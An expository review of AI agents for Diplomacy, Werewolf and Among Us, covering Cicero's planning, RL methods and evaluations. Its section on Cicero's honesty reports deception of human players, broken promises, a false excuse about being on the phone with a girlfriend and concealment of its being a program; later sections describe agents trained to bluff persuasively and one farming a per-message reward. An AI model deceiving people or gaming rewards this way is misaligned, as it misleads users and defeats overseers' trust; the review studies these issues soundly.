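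In simulated games against six agents that imitate people, however, Cicero scored 32.0% on average, while a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%. Brown and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the imitation agents. In human games, sending many friendly messages tends to go with friendly behaviour, so these agents cooperate with whoever writes most, and a version without filters writes more. When the team made Cicero send about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50.4%. People would not be so easily swayed by the number of messages, so these games are weak evidence of how much intents help with human partners.

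### The piKL calculation

Cicero's own forecasts start from a network similar to the imitation agents', so false messages can mislead them too. In one position, the network gave a 94% probability that England would ship an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had made no such agreement, but the network now gave an 85% probability that the army would go to Belgium. People usually write such thanks after a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat the thanks as proof of one.

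Cicero's protection against this is an algorithm called piKL. It treats the imitation network's forecast as an anchor policy and assumes that players pursue their own interests while staying fairly close to it. In symbols, player $i$ picks a policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected value, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the others and $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy. The KL divergence,

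$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)},$$

is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from the anchor. If $Q(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$ given what the others are doing, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

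Take a neighbour who has promised Cicero a truce. The anchor gives a probability of 0.8 to keeping it and 0.2 to betraying it, and the two actions are worth 1.0 and 1.5 to the neighbour. The odds of betrayal start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the value difference multiplies them by $\exp(0.5/\lambda)$:

- At $\lambda = 5$ the factor is 1.11, and the probability of betrayal is 0.22, barely above the anchor.
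- At $\lambda = 0.5$ the factor is 2.72, and the probability is 0.40.
- At $\lambda = 0.1$ the factor is 148, and the probability is 0.97.

The penalty explains the difference. Moving the probability of betrayal from 0.2 to 0.97 raises the neighbour's expected value by about 0.39 and produces a KL divergence of about 1.45. The resulting penalty is about 0.15 at $\lambda = 0.1$, well below the gain, but more than 7 at $\lambda = 5$.

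piKL repeats this step because the neighbour's values depend on what Cicero does, and Cicero's values depend on what the neighbour does. Each round updates both policies and averages the result with earlier rounds. Cicero ran 256 rounds for each pair, each time drawing $\lambda$ from six numbers between 0.001 and 0.3. These numbers are small because Cicero measures value as a share of the final score. Because $\lambda$ varies, the forecast covers both people who mostly do what the conversation suggests and people who take any advantage they can.

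Dialogue affects the calculation only through the anchor. Suppose the neighbour sends a friendly message that raises the anchor probability of keeping the truce from 0.8 to 0.95. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the forecast probability of betrayal drops from 0.40 to 0.13. At $\lambda = 0.1$, where the gain from betrayal carries more weight, it drops only from 0.97 to 0.89.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how England's reply changes Cicero's plan when Cicero, playing France, offers to end their war. If England accepts and promises to withdraw its fleet, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that it will, pulls back its own fleet and starts moving armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks first. If England accepts on condition that France also vacates two valuable regions, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps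 its armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

### Reinforcement learning without conversation

The values in the calculation come from RL. A value network estimates each player's final score from a position, and a policy network proposes strong moves that people might overlook. Human data alone, about 100,000 finished games, was not enough for this because the final result of a game is a very noisy guide to how good a position was six turns earlier.

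In self-play, the two networks saw the board and recent orders but no messages, because simulating conversations between seven players over millions of turns would have required far too much computation. The team relied instead on the effect of conversation on players' orders. When two people have made a private agreement, their orders fit together, and a network that imitates all seven players' orders jointly reproduces such patterns without seeing the messages. During self-play, a variant of piKL penalised the agents for departing from this joint imitation policy, so they continued to coordinate as people do.

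RL clearly improved Cicero's planning. When the researchers replaced the RL value network with one trained only on human games, Cicero's score against the six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%. But RL did not change the dialogue model's weights, and self-play never tested which messages win games.

### Forty games against people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods, sending 5,277 messages. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

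The other players did not know that Cicero was a program. The team hid this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and because some players in an earlier experiment without dialogue had tried to find the bot to attack it. Meta told everyone after the experiment. One player had voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but nobody's messages during play showed that they had noticed.

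Bakhtin and colleagues report that some of Cicero's messages contradicted the board or its own plans. In one test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. The researchers suspect that the five-minute limit made such mistakes less noticeable, since people in a hurry make them too, and that slower games with longer discussions would be harder.

Cicero was designed to consider dialogue only for its effect on the current turn's moves, and had no model of how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Because intents listed only moves, the planner couldn't use them to ask a question, explain a decision or release information at the right moment. The league result doesn't show how much of Cicero's performance came from talk and how much from tactics, a question that Wongkamjan and colleagues examined in 2024.

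### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues reject this description in their survey *AI Deception* (2023; published in *Patterns* in 2024). After going through the game transcripts, they accuse Cicero of premeditated deception, betrayal and outright lies.

Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. In the same game, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another example, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said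 it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The broken agreements follow directly from how Cicero works. It has no separate record of its promises. A promise survives only as text in the conversation, where it raises the anchor probability of the promised orders. At the end of the talks, Cicero plays the orders that maximise

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

With this setting the anchor has little effect. If it assigns probability 0.8 to keeping a promise and 0.2 to breaking it, Cicero breaks the promise as soon as doing so adds more than $0.003 \times \log 4 \approx 0.004$, or less than half a percentage point, to its expected share of the final score. Even at 0.99 to 0.01, an advantage of 1.4 percentage points is enough. So Cicero can tell England truthfully that its armies will hold, receive a message from Germany that changes the forecast, and attack England the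 same turn. The value network doesn't take messages as input, so its estimates can't account for the trust Cicero loses by breaking its word.

Park and colleagues argue that the North Sea case can't be a change of plan, because Cicero plotted with Germany first. They are right about the order of events, but the case could also be explained without a long-term scheme. Intents tie a message to the planner's choice only for the current turn. For later turns, the network that imitates people supplies the moves, and it works from the conversation between the two players concerned. A list of moves also can't express a conditional promise, such as one to defend England if somebody invades. Cicero could therefore give Germany and England incompatible assurances about the future without having planned to do either.

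"Premeditated" is probably the wrong word, since Cicero doesn't plan its messages beyond the current turn, but that is only a partial defence. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they deliberately do not require the system to have beliefs or goals. England ended up with a false belief that helped Cicero win. The filter that removes messages with poor expected results also favours messages that make the listener act in Cicero's interest, and it does not test whether they are true.

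The girlfriend story looks more like imitation than strategy, because people in online games give such excuses. A list of 100 blocked phrases could not catch them all. The story was still a lie to someone who thought they were talking to a person.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler kind of deception, based on an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. He said that the program often fell silent before turning on another player, because its candidate messages were honest about the coming attack and the filters rejected them all as strategically harmful. (In the published description, the strategic filter removes only three messages out of eight, so other filters probably contributed.) On the next turn, if Cicero still needed the player, it would often apologise for not having seen their message in time. Players frequently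 accepted this as an honest mistake, at least the first time.

RL was not used to train Cicero's dialogue model, so Dharna and colleagues' description of this excuse as a strategy learned through RL is misleading. Zijlstra's own explanation is more convincing. In the human games, players often write such an apology after a silence, and the dialogue model imitated them after the filters had caused Cicero's silence. An intent can't prevent the false excuse because it concerns future moves, while the excuse is about the past.

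"Largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero wrote about its own moves in the current turn, at the time it wrote it. The phrase is too generous as a description of Cicero as a negotiating partner, since most people would also expect an honest partner to keep promises or give notice before breaking them. Neither side of the dispute reports how often Cicero kept its word. Park and colleagues show selected cases, and Meta's ratings cover messages in 126 prepared positions. A count of kept and broken promises, compared with the same count for the human players, would be more informative than either.

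One way around the problem is to change the rules of negotiation. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, also from December 2022, describes Diplomacy agents that negotiate through a fixed protocol and can make binding contracts about their moves. These agents started from networks that imitated people and improved through RL, but they don't use ordinary language, so they could not have played in Cicero's league.

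### Diplomacy agents after Cicero

The most direct challenge to Cicero's results came from DipLLM (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a language model fine-tuned for "no-press" Diplomacy, the version without communication. It reads a text description of the board and writes orders. Asking a language model for all the orders at once works badly, because a player may have up to 34 units with about 26 options each. DipLLM therefore chooses an order for one unit at a time, with the orders already chosen included in the prompt.

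The fine-tuning uses Cicero's kind of planning. The researchers generated games with DipNet, an older network that imitates people, and used a form of piKL, with DipNet as the anchor, to calculate how good each set of orders was. They trained the language model to reproduce the orders in this data, giving more weight to those with higher values. RL contributed indirectly, through the value function in the piKL calculation; the language model itself never learned by playing for reward.

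Choosing orders one by one and fine-tuning were both necessary. Against six copies of DipNet, the untrained model scored 0.2% when it chose all orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them one by one. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.8% and 29.4%.

In a pool of agents that included Cicero's no-press player, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. Cicero played those games without its search, but DipLLM also kept an above-average win rate against six Ciceros that did use search. Xu and colleagues estimated that DipLLM trained on 1.5% as much data as Cicero, based on the number of graphics processors used, because Cicero's paper gives no exact amount. The reduction is impressive even if the estimate is far off, but it applies only to the planning half of Cicero, since DipLLM doesn't negotiate.

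In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, without fine-tuning. They improved the text description of the board until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game. Larger models played best. The same model chooses the orders and writes the messages, but nothing like Cicero's intents forces the two to agree. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) sorts the messages of people and language models into tactics, such as reassurance or talk about a specific move, and examines which tactics are associated with success.

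RL was finally applied to the messages themselves in 2026, when Yan, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, on full Diplomacy. They used the software from Duffy's group for this work, published as *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The model negotiates in ordinary language, keeps a diary and submits orders, all by calling commands. Because RL trains the model that writes the messages, this is a reward-tuned design.

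The method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), needs no critic. The model plays 16 games from the same starting conditions, and training compares each game's total reward with the group average. Training then makes everything the model did in above-average games more probable, including its messages. The model receives 1 point for each supply centre it gains, loses 1 point for each it loses, and receives a further 0.2 for each centre above the starting number. Each message it sends during the negotiation phases adds 0.02. Unlike Cicero's designers, the team used no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

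Yan and colleagues analysed two large runs. One improved and the other levelled off, apparently because its model never properly learned the command for ending a phase. In the successful run, the model increasingly asked other players for information and caught its own reasoning errors. It also adopted the persona of Napoleon and used royal titles. Late in training it began sending the same message repeatedly, unsurprisingly, since fifty messages earned the same reward as capturing a supply centre. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

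The work was meant to find out how behaviour changes during training, so it includes no games against people or Cicero, and we don't know which would win. Some of the learned behaviour seems useful. A Qwen3 model with no Diplomacy training was given a prompt describing ten of the patterns, such as building coalitions and returning favours. Its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, with ten games in each condition.

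## How do Werewolf agents learn what to say when roles are hidden?

Cicero's language model puts a plan of board moves into words. Werewolf has no board, so players have little evidence except each other's statements and votes, and most don't know who is on their side.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, built an agent for a seven-player version of the game. (The work first appeared in 2023.) Two players are Werewolves and know each other. The other five form the village: a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary Villagers, each of whom knows only their own role. A round goes like this:

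1. At night, the Werewolves choose a player to kill. The Seer picks a player and learns whether that player is a Werewolf. The Doctor picks a player to protect, possibly themselves, without knowing whom the Werewolves have chosen.
2. In the morning, everyone learns who died, if anyone did.
3. The survivors speak once each, in a fixed order, and may lie about anything.
4. Everyone votes at the same moment or abstains. The player with the most votes leaves the game without revealing their role.

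The village wins once both Werewolves are out. The Werewolves win as soon as they are as numerous as everyone else.

This leaves the village little room for error. Suppose the Doctor never protects the right player. After the first night, two Werewolves face four others. If the village then votes out an innocent player, the next kill makes it two against two, and the Werewolves win. A village that voted at random would have a 2/6 chance of removing a Werewolf on the first day and, if it succeeded, a 1/4 chance of removing the other on the second. It would therefore win about 8% of games.

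### Why a prompted model is predictable

A language model can follow these rules and argue fluently, but its choices are predictable even when it has worked out that they shouldn't be. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 100 times to reason about the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors and then play. Every time, it concluded that it should choose at random with equal probabilities, but it clearly favored rock, which an opponent could exploit by always playing paper.

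They found similar biases in Werewolf, using an agent that reasons about everyone's roles and then produces a single action:

- On the first night, the Werewolves know nothing about the other players, so they should pick a victim at random. The model clearly favoured Player 0, and a Doctor who noticed this could protect Player 0 every time.
- The Doctor should protect themselves on the first night. The model protected somebody else with probability 0.38.
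- When two players both claimed to be the Seer, ordinary Villagers abstained with probability 0.69, although at least one of the two had to be lying.

The advice for the Doctor follows from each player's chance of being the target. If the Werewolves choose at random among the five village players, they choose the Doctor with probability 1/5, or 20%. To the Doctor, any other player has a 4/6 chance of belonging to the village and, if so, a 1/5 chance of being the target, so the combined probability is 2/15, or about 13%.

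The researchers attribute these biases to the models' training text. Newer models may have weaker or different biases, but there is no particular reason to expect that sampling words from a model will produce the probabilities a game requires.

### Three candidates and a small network that picks one

Xu and colleagues' agent uses a propose-then-choose design. The language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) first guesses each player's role from the discussion, states its confidence, explains its reasoning and cites its evidence. The program converts each guess and its confidence into a reliability score for that player. For example, a player labeled a Werewolf with confidence 9 out of 10 gets a reliability of 11 − 9 = 2. The program then drops statements that the model never cites and sorts the others into two lists, with statements by players who score above 6 listed as potential truths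 and the rest as potential deceptions.

The model then proposes three candidates. The program requests all three at once for a night action or a vote, but one at a time for a statement. Each new request for a statement includes the earlier candidates and calls for a strategically different one. In one example, a Werewolf could claim to be the Seer and accuse Player 1, cast doubt on Players 2 and 3, or say little and watch. Fourth and fifth candidates added much less variety.

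A small neural network, the policy, chooses among the candidates. It has three inputs:

- a list of numbers that records the player's own role, who is alive, past night actions, deaths and votes, and the model's guesses about the others;
- an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text) of the sorted record and guesses;
- an embedding of each candidate together with the reasoning behind it.

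From these it computes a vector $s$ for the situation and a vector $c_k$ of the same length $d$ for each candidate. The probability of candidate $k$ is

$$\pi(k \mid s) = \frac{\exp(s \cdot c_k/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(s \cdot c_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

so a candidate becomes more probable the better its vector matches the situation. An ordinary policy network has one output for each action on a fixed list, whereas this one can score sentences that nobody has written before.

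Each winner of a training game receives 100 points and each loser receives −100. Agents also receive smaller rewards during the game, such as 5 points for a successful kill or rescue, 2 for a Seer who finds a Werewolf and 1 for a vote against a Werewolf. They receive no direct reward for what they say, so if a false claim to be the Seer helps the Werewolves, the policy can learn this only from the votes and the final result.

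The policy first learns to imitate prompted agents, then trains for 10 million steps with MAPPO, a multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a critic. In every game, four players use the policy being trained and three use fixed policies from a population. The population starts with six prompted agents with set styles, such as a Werewolf who accuses people aggressively or a villager who hides their role. The researchers gradually add earlier versions of the trained policy. Variety helps because strategies in such games can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and an agent that plays only against itself may keep adapting to its own latest strategy.

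The language model's weights stay fixed, because fine-tuning it would take far more data and computing power than training a small network. The policy can therefore work with other models too. When Xu and colleagues attached it, without retraining, to an agent built on GPT-4, that agent's win rate against their original agents rose from 23% to 35%. With the much weaker LLaMA-7B, the rate rose from 14% to 19%.

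### How much the policy helped

The researchers tested their agent in a round-robin tournament against four others. ReAct prompts a model to reason and then act. ReCon, designed for the related game Avalon, also makes the model reconsider its plan from the other players' point of view. Concurrent retrieves and reflects on past experience. Atomic imitates Cicero's design of planning first and then speaking. A policy trained by RL picks one of 13 fixed moves, such as "claim to be the Seer", and the model puts it into words.

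Each pairing played 100 games, with five copies of one agent as the village and two copies of another as the Werewolves. Xu and colleagues' agent had the highest win rate on both sides against every opponent. The following results are for villages facing that agent's Werewolves, and they include a second set of games in which the village players stayed silent during discussions.

| Agent playing the village | Wins when it speaks | Wins when it is silent |
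|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 16% | 5% |
| ReCon | 20% | 4% |
| Concurrent | 22% | 4% |
| Atomic | 27% | 5% |
| Xu and colleagues' agent | 30% | 6% |

Silent villages did no better than random elimination would, so discussion clearly matters. The trained agent's lead over ReAct is large enough to take seriously, but its lead over Atomic is too small, because with 100 games a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed menu of 13 moves is too coarse. A Werewolf whose partner is under suspicion might defend the partner, change the subject or join the accusers, and none of the moves reliably produces any of these. Their argument is reasonable, but the village results alone don't establish it.

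Removing parts of the agent one after another lowered the village's win rate. It fell from 30% to 23% when the language model, instead of the policy, chose among the candidate actions. It was 22% when the model produced only one action, and 16% when the model also skipped the reasoning about roles. Generating several candidates made almost no difference by itself because the model's choice among them was also biased. A policy trained only by self-play reached 26%.

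One comparison isolates the effect of using RL to choose statements. When the RL policy chose night actions and votes but the language model wrote its statements unaided, the agent won 28% of games as the village and 66% as the Werewolves, compared with 30% and 70% for the full agent. Without RL, the figures were 22% and 61%. Choosing better statements therefore accounts for perhaps two of the eight points that RL gained for the village, and four of the nine it gained for the Werewolves. The uncertainties are as large as these differences, but the pattern makes sense because Villagers can usually tell the truth, while a Werewolf needs a convincing lie.

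Xu and colleagues call their trained agent "human-level" based on games with 160 ordinary adult recruits, who were fluent in English and were told which players were programs. When playing with six people, the agent and a person in the same seat each won 52% of their games, while a purely prompted agent won 42%. When playing with six copies of the trained agent, another copy won 50%, a person 48% and the prompted agent 42%. Each figure combines 100 games as a villager and 100 as a Werewolf.

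Some of the agent's lies were quite skilful. In one game, a Werewolf that spoke last noticed that nobody had claimed to be the Seer, so it claimed the role and accused an innocent player, and nobody was left to contradict it. But in other games, Werewolves accidentally revealed their own role, or claimed to be the Doctor one day and said the next that they had no information from the night.

The policy can avoid such a blunder only if the model has also proposed something better. Suppose one in twenty of the model's proposals is strong. Three independent proposals then include at least one strong statement in $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$ of cases. In the other 86%, even the best policy has to choose among mediocre statements.

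### Changing what the model proposes

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) try to remove this limit by training the language model too. Their method, Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), repeats a cycle of three steps.

The language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays 1,000 games against itself. At each discussion turn, it proposes three statements and says one of them, chosen at random. The program converts all the statements into embeddings and groups them with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together. The first cycle uses three groups for Werewolves and two for each of the other roles, and every later cycle adds one group per role.

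**Solving the smaller game.** Each statement now counts only as a choice of group, so the game has a finite list of actions. That makes it possible to use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method best known from poker programs. CFR simulates many games and keeps a running total for each action $a$ in each situation:

$$R_t(a) = R_{t-1}(a) + u(a) - u(\sigma_t).$$

Here $u(a)$ is the expected result of taking action $a$, and $u(\sigma_t)$ is the expected result of the current strategy. The total, called regret, measures how much better the player would have done with that action. In the next strategy, each action with positive regret has a probability proportional to that regret, and the others have probability zero. If a Werewolf's totals are 6 for posing as an ordinary Villager, 2 for posing as the Seer and −8 for admitting its role, it will pose as a Villager with probability 0.75,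 pose as the Seer with probability 0.25 and never admit its role. Mixing these actions keeps false Seer claims rare enough to be believed.

The solution to the small game ranks the groups, and therefore the three statements that the model proposed at each turn. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then fine-tunes the model to make the better-ranked statements more probable. The paper describes statements with *lower* regret as the preferred ones, which is backwards under its own formula and probably a sign error. The fine-tuned model plays another 1,000 games, and the new statements form new groups.

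The changes in the groups suggest that the repair works. In the first cycle, one of the three Werewolf groups consisted of accidental confessions. This group later disappeared, and new ones formed around invented Seer results and the defence of an accused partner. Against the final version of the agent, the Werewolves' win rate rose over three cycles from 54% to 63% to 73%, and the village's rose from 18% to 23% to 27%. The village's accuracy at recognising Werewolves also rose, from 59% to 72%.

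Fine-tuning helped LSPO win more games. After one cycle, it won 30% of games as the village and 70% as the Werewolves, compared with 25% and 63% for a version that solved the small game but, instead of fine-tuning the model, only showed it example statements from the chosen group. LSPO's advantage over the 2023 agent is less certain. Averaged across the two sides, LSPO won 50% of games against its own final version and the 2023 agent won 47% against the same opponent, with reported variation of about ten points either way.

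The grouping is also coarse. Even in the third cycle, Werewolves have only five groups and every other role has four. A player can accuse any of six others, so there are too few groups to separate statements by both the kind of claim and whom it is about. "I am the Seer and Player 2 is a Werewolf" may well end up in the same group as the identical claim about Player 5, although the two should lead to different votes. All statements in a group also receive the same rating, so if a clumsy bluff and a convincing one fall into the same group, fine-tuning won't favor the convincing one.

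### The same agents against other opponents

Two later papers, *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) and *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), tested both agents again with different opponents and language models. The two papers call the 2023 agent SLA, for "strategic language agent". The first row of this table repeats the LSPO researchers' own results, the second comes from *The Stackelberg Speaker*, and the last two come from *CaM-Wolf*.

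| Test | ReAct | SLA | LSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the final LSPO agent | 38% | 47% | 50% |
| Randomly mixed teams, mainly using Gemini-2.5-Flash | 35.0% | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| Against ReAct, all using Qwen2.5-72B | 50% | 57% | 58% |
| Against ReAct using GPT-4o | 50% (GPT-4o) | 60% (GPT-4o) | 48% (Qwen2.5-72B) |

In the mixed teams, SLA barely beat plain ReAct, partly because an agent in one seat out of seven has less influence than one that controls a whole side. The last two rows show how much the underlying model matters. LSPO won 58% of games against opponents using the same model, but 48% against ReAct on GPT-4o. That was still better than ReAct on LSPO's base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which won 44% against the same opponents. A Werewolf win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the opponent, the underlying model and the make-up of the teams.

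These experiments also simplify conversation by having everyone speak once a day in a set order. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) deals with Werewolf agents that must also decide when to speak.

### Training the speaker itself

Most of the strongest agents since 2025 train the model that writes the statements, or at least the one that reasons before them. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MaKTO, a reward-tuned agent for a nine-player game with three Werewolves. The paper argues against both older approaches because a fixed menu of moves reduces language to too few categories, and a list of candidates limits the agent to what the model happens to propose.

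Seventeen experienced players first recorded 331 games along with the reasoning behind each decision, and the researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter model to imitate them. The model then played games with a variety of other models, and the researchers labelled its individual moves as desirable or unacceptable. They used rules of thumb to judge votes and night actions, judged a player's speech by the votes that player received, and used GPT-4o to check speeches for factual errors. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) trains on such labels directly and, unlike DPO, doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt.

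MaKTO won an average of 61% of its games across a set of seven models that included itself. GPT-4o won 50%, and an agent that uses an RL policy to choose actions and a language model to put them into words won 55%. In ablations with a smaller model, training on games against varied opponents gave an average win rate of 53%, compared with 48% for self-play. Labelling every move in a won game as desirable and every move in a lost game as unacceptable lowered the win rate to 46%, from 50% with imitation alone, while labelling moves individually raised it to 55%.

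MaKTO won 12 of 20 games against people who had each played more than 1,000 games, but with so few games its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. When players judged whether each participant was a person or a program, they were right about MaKTO 48.9% of the time and about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. Most of MaKTO's resemblance to people came from imitating the experts, since players were right about the model only 53.0% of the time even before the KTO training.

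*The Stackelberg Speaker* trains the wording alone. A large model drafts a statement and lists three replies it would like to hear from the next player and three it would not. A Werewolf might hope for "I suspect Player 4 too", for example. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters then rewrites the draft, and its reward for the rewritten statement $u$ is

$$R(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log P(\text{wanted reply}_k \mid u) - \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log P(\text{unwanted reply}_k \mid u).$$

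A third model, with fixed weights, estimates the probabilities. Every statement therefore gets its own immediate reward, unlike in SLA's training, and a convincing bluff can score higher than a clumsy one. Adding the rewriter raised the win rate in mixed teams from 38.6% to 44.7% for LSPO and from 35.0% to 39.7% for ReAct. The statements also grew longer. The reward measures only the effect on the next speaker, so it doesn't penalize a lie that convinces that player but is exposed a day later.

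*CaM-Wolf* focuses on inferring the hidden roles. Its model must cite evidence for each guess, and it gains a point for every correct role and loses one for every wrong role. To check that the evidence is relevant, a second model deletes a cited observation from the record and repeats the inference. If the conclusion stays the same, the agent loses part of its reward. The trained agent won 70% of games against ReAct on the same model, a higher rate than SLA or LSPO. Against GPT-4o it won 60%, the same as SLA. After the second day's discussion, it identified only 32.6% of roles correctly, compared with 22.4% for ReAct. In five-player games that each included one of 16 volunteers, it won 46.8% and the volunteers won 45.2%.

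The highest win rates come from Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They began by rewarding a single agent only for winning. In Werewolf, its average reward reached 0.88 but ended at 0.38. This agrees with the MaKTO results. A win depends on so many players' statements, votes and mistakes that it is a poor measure of any one message.

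They then trained a whole side at once and rewarded two intermediate results: how accurately the agents identify hidden roles, and whether the other players vote the way the agents intended. An experiment with prompts alone suggests why both are necessary. Instructing Qwen3-4B to plan its influence on others cut the village's win rate from 21% to 12%, while instructing it to track roles as well raised it to 34%. An agent that persuades other players without knowing who the Werewolves are can easily lead the village to vote against the wrong player.

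After training, the village side of a nine-player game played 100 games against each of nine opposing models, most of them much newer than those in the earlier experiments. It won between 72% (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96% of the games against each model, including 94% against Qwen3.7-Max. In nearly all the earlier work, the village had been the weaker side.

However, one trained model controlled all six village players and another all three Werewolves. Six players who vote together always outvote three. The trained players might also recognise each other by writing style, which would let them identify the Werewolves without deducing anything from what they said. The agents' moderate accuracy at naming roles (0.52 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect) doesn't suggest that they identified everyone this way. Only games with mixed teams could rule it out.

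The trained village also scored higher in blind ratings of complete games, averaging 2.52 out of 5 compared with 1.43 before training. The article attributes the ratings to invited people but also mentions an overlap between its evaluator and the opponent Qwen3.7-Plus, so a language model probably supplied some of the ratings. The score for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which was not a statistically significant difference, and the trained agents still made repetitive accusations and suddenly changed whom they suspected.

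## Can reward teach a language model to persuade, detect lies or keep a bargain?

The strongest Werewolf agents came from training the model that speaks and rewarding it for intermediate results instead of wins. This is partly because a win or loss gives little information about any one remark. Suppose a remark raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. It would take about 5,000 games with the remark and 5,000 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Rewarding wins also reinforces the bad remarks in a winning game along with the good ones.

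Zhang and colleagues, who trained those agents, found that a reward for winning was enough for one role in Avalon, the Assassin. In this game, a good team tries to complete missions while hidden evil players sabotage them. If the good team succeeds, the Assassin can still win the game for the evil team by identifying which player is Merlin. An agent that always played the Assassin improved steadily, while agents in three other roles showed no such clear improvement. The Assassin's result depends largely on one guess, so winning is a fair measure of how good the guess was. But the trained Assassin hardly spoke, giving short replies of agreement during the missions and discussions and focusing on the guess.

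### Separate lessons for listening and speaking

To teach a model to talk, a designer needs a reward that arrives soon after each message. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) designs such a reward for a text game based on Among Us. Four crewmates and one impostor move around a small grid of rooms, and each player sees only the room it is in. The impostor tries to kill the crewmates, who have tasks to finish and see nothing while they work on one.

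When a player reports a body, the survivors each speak twice, in random order, using at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per message. They then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing the tasks or ejecting the impostor, and the impostor wins once only one crewmate is left. Unlike in Werewolf, players can support an accusation with something they saw, such as who walked away from the room where the body was.

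Each agent is a copy of RWKV, a language model that receives observations as text and generates both the agent's moves and its messages. The main experiments use a version with 1.5 billion parameters. Sarkar and colleagues chose RWKV because the record of one player's game can be tens of thousands of tokens long, and the computation RWKV needs per token doesn't grow with the length of the record.

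**Listening.** Before the discussion and after every message, the simulator asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for at that moment. The answers don't affect the game, but they show how probable each crewmate thinks it is that a given player is the impostor. The simulator knows the true impostor, $q$, so it can compute a listening loss for each crewmate,

$$L = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard so far. A crewmate that gives the true impostor a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.20, and one that gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Training lowers this loss directly, in the same way that pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word. It is therefore ordinary supervised learning, and it doesn't need any recorded human games.

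**Speaking.** There is no correct answer to the question of what to say, so the speaker learns by RL. Let $B_t$ be the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities for the true impostor after a message, and $B_{t'}$ the same sum before it. The speaker's reward is

$$r = B_t - B_{t'}.$$

Suppose the impostor has killed one crewmate and three crewmates are left. One of them speaks, and the average probability that the other two assign to the true impostor rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If the speaker's own belief stays the same, the sum over all three crewmates rises by $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, which is the speaker's reward. A message that moved both listeners back to 0.3 would give its speaker a reward of $-0.4$. If the first speaker's own belief also rises by 0.2, the reward is 0.6, although the listeners are no better informed than when the speaker's belief stays the same.

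Crewmates train on the listening loss, the speaking reward and the ordinary reward for winning and finishing tasks. Impostors have no listening loss, and their speaking reward has the opposite sign, so an impostor gains 0.4 when its message lowers the sum by 0.4. Crewmates first train against a fixed impostor. After that, each side trains against earlier versions of the other.

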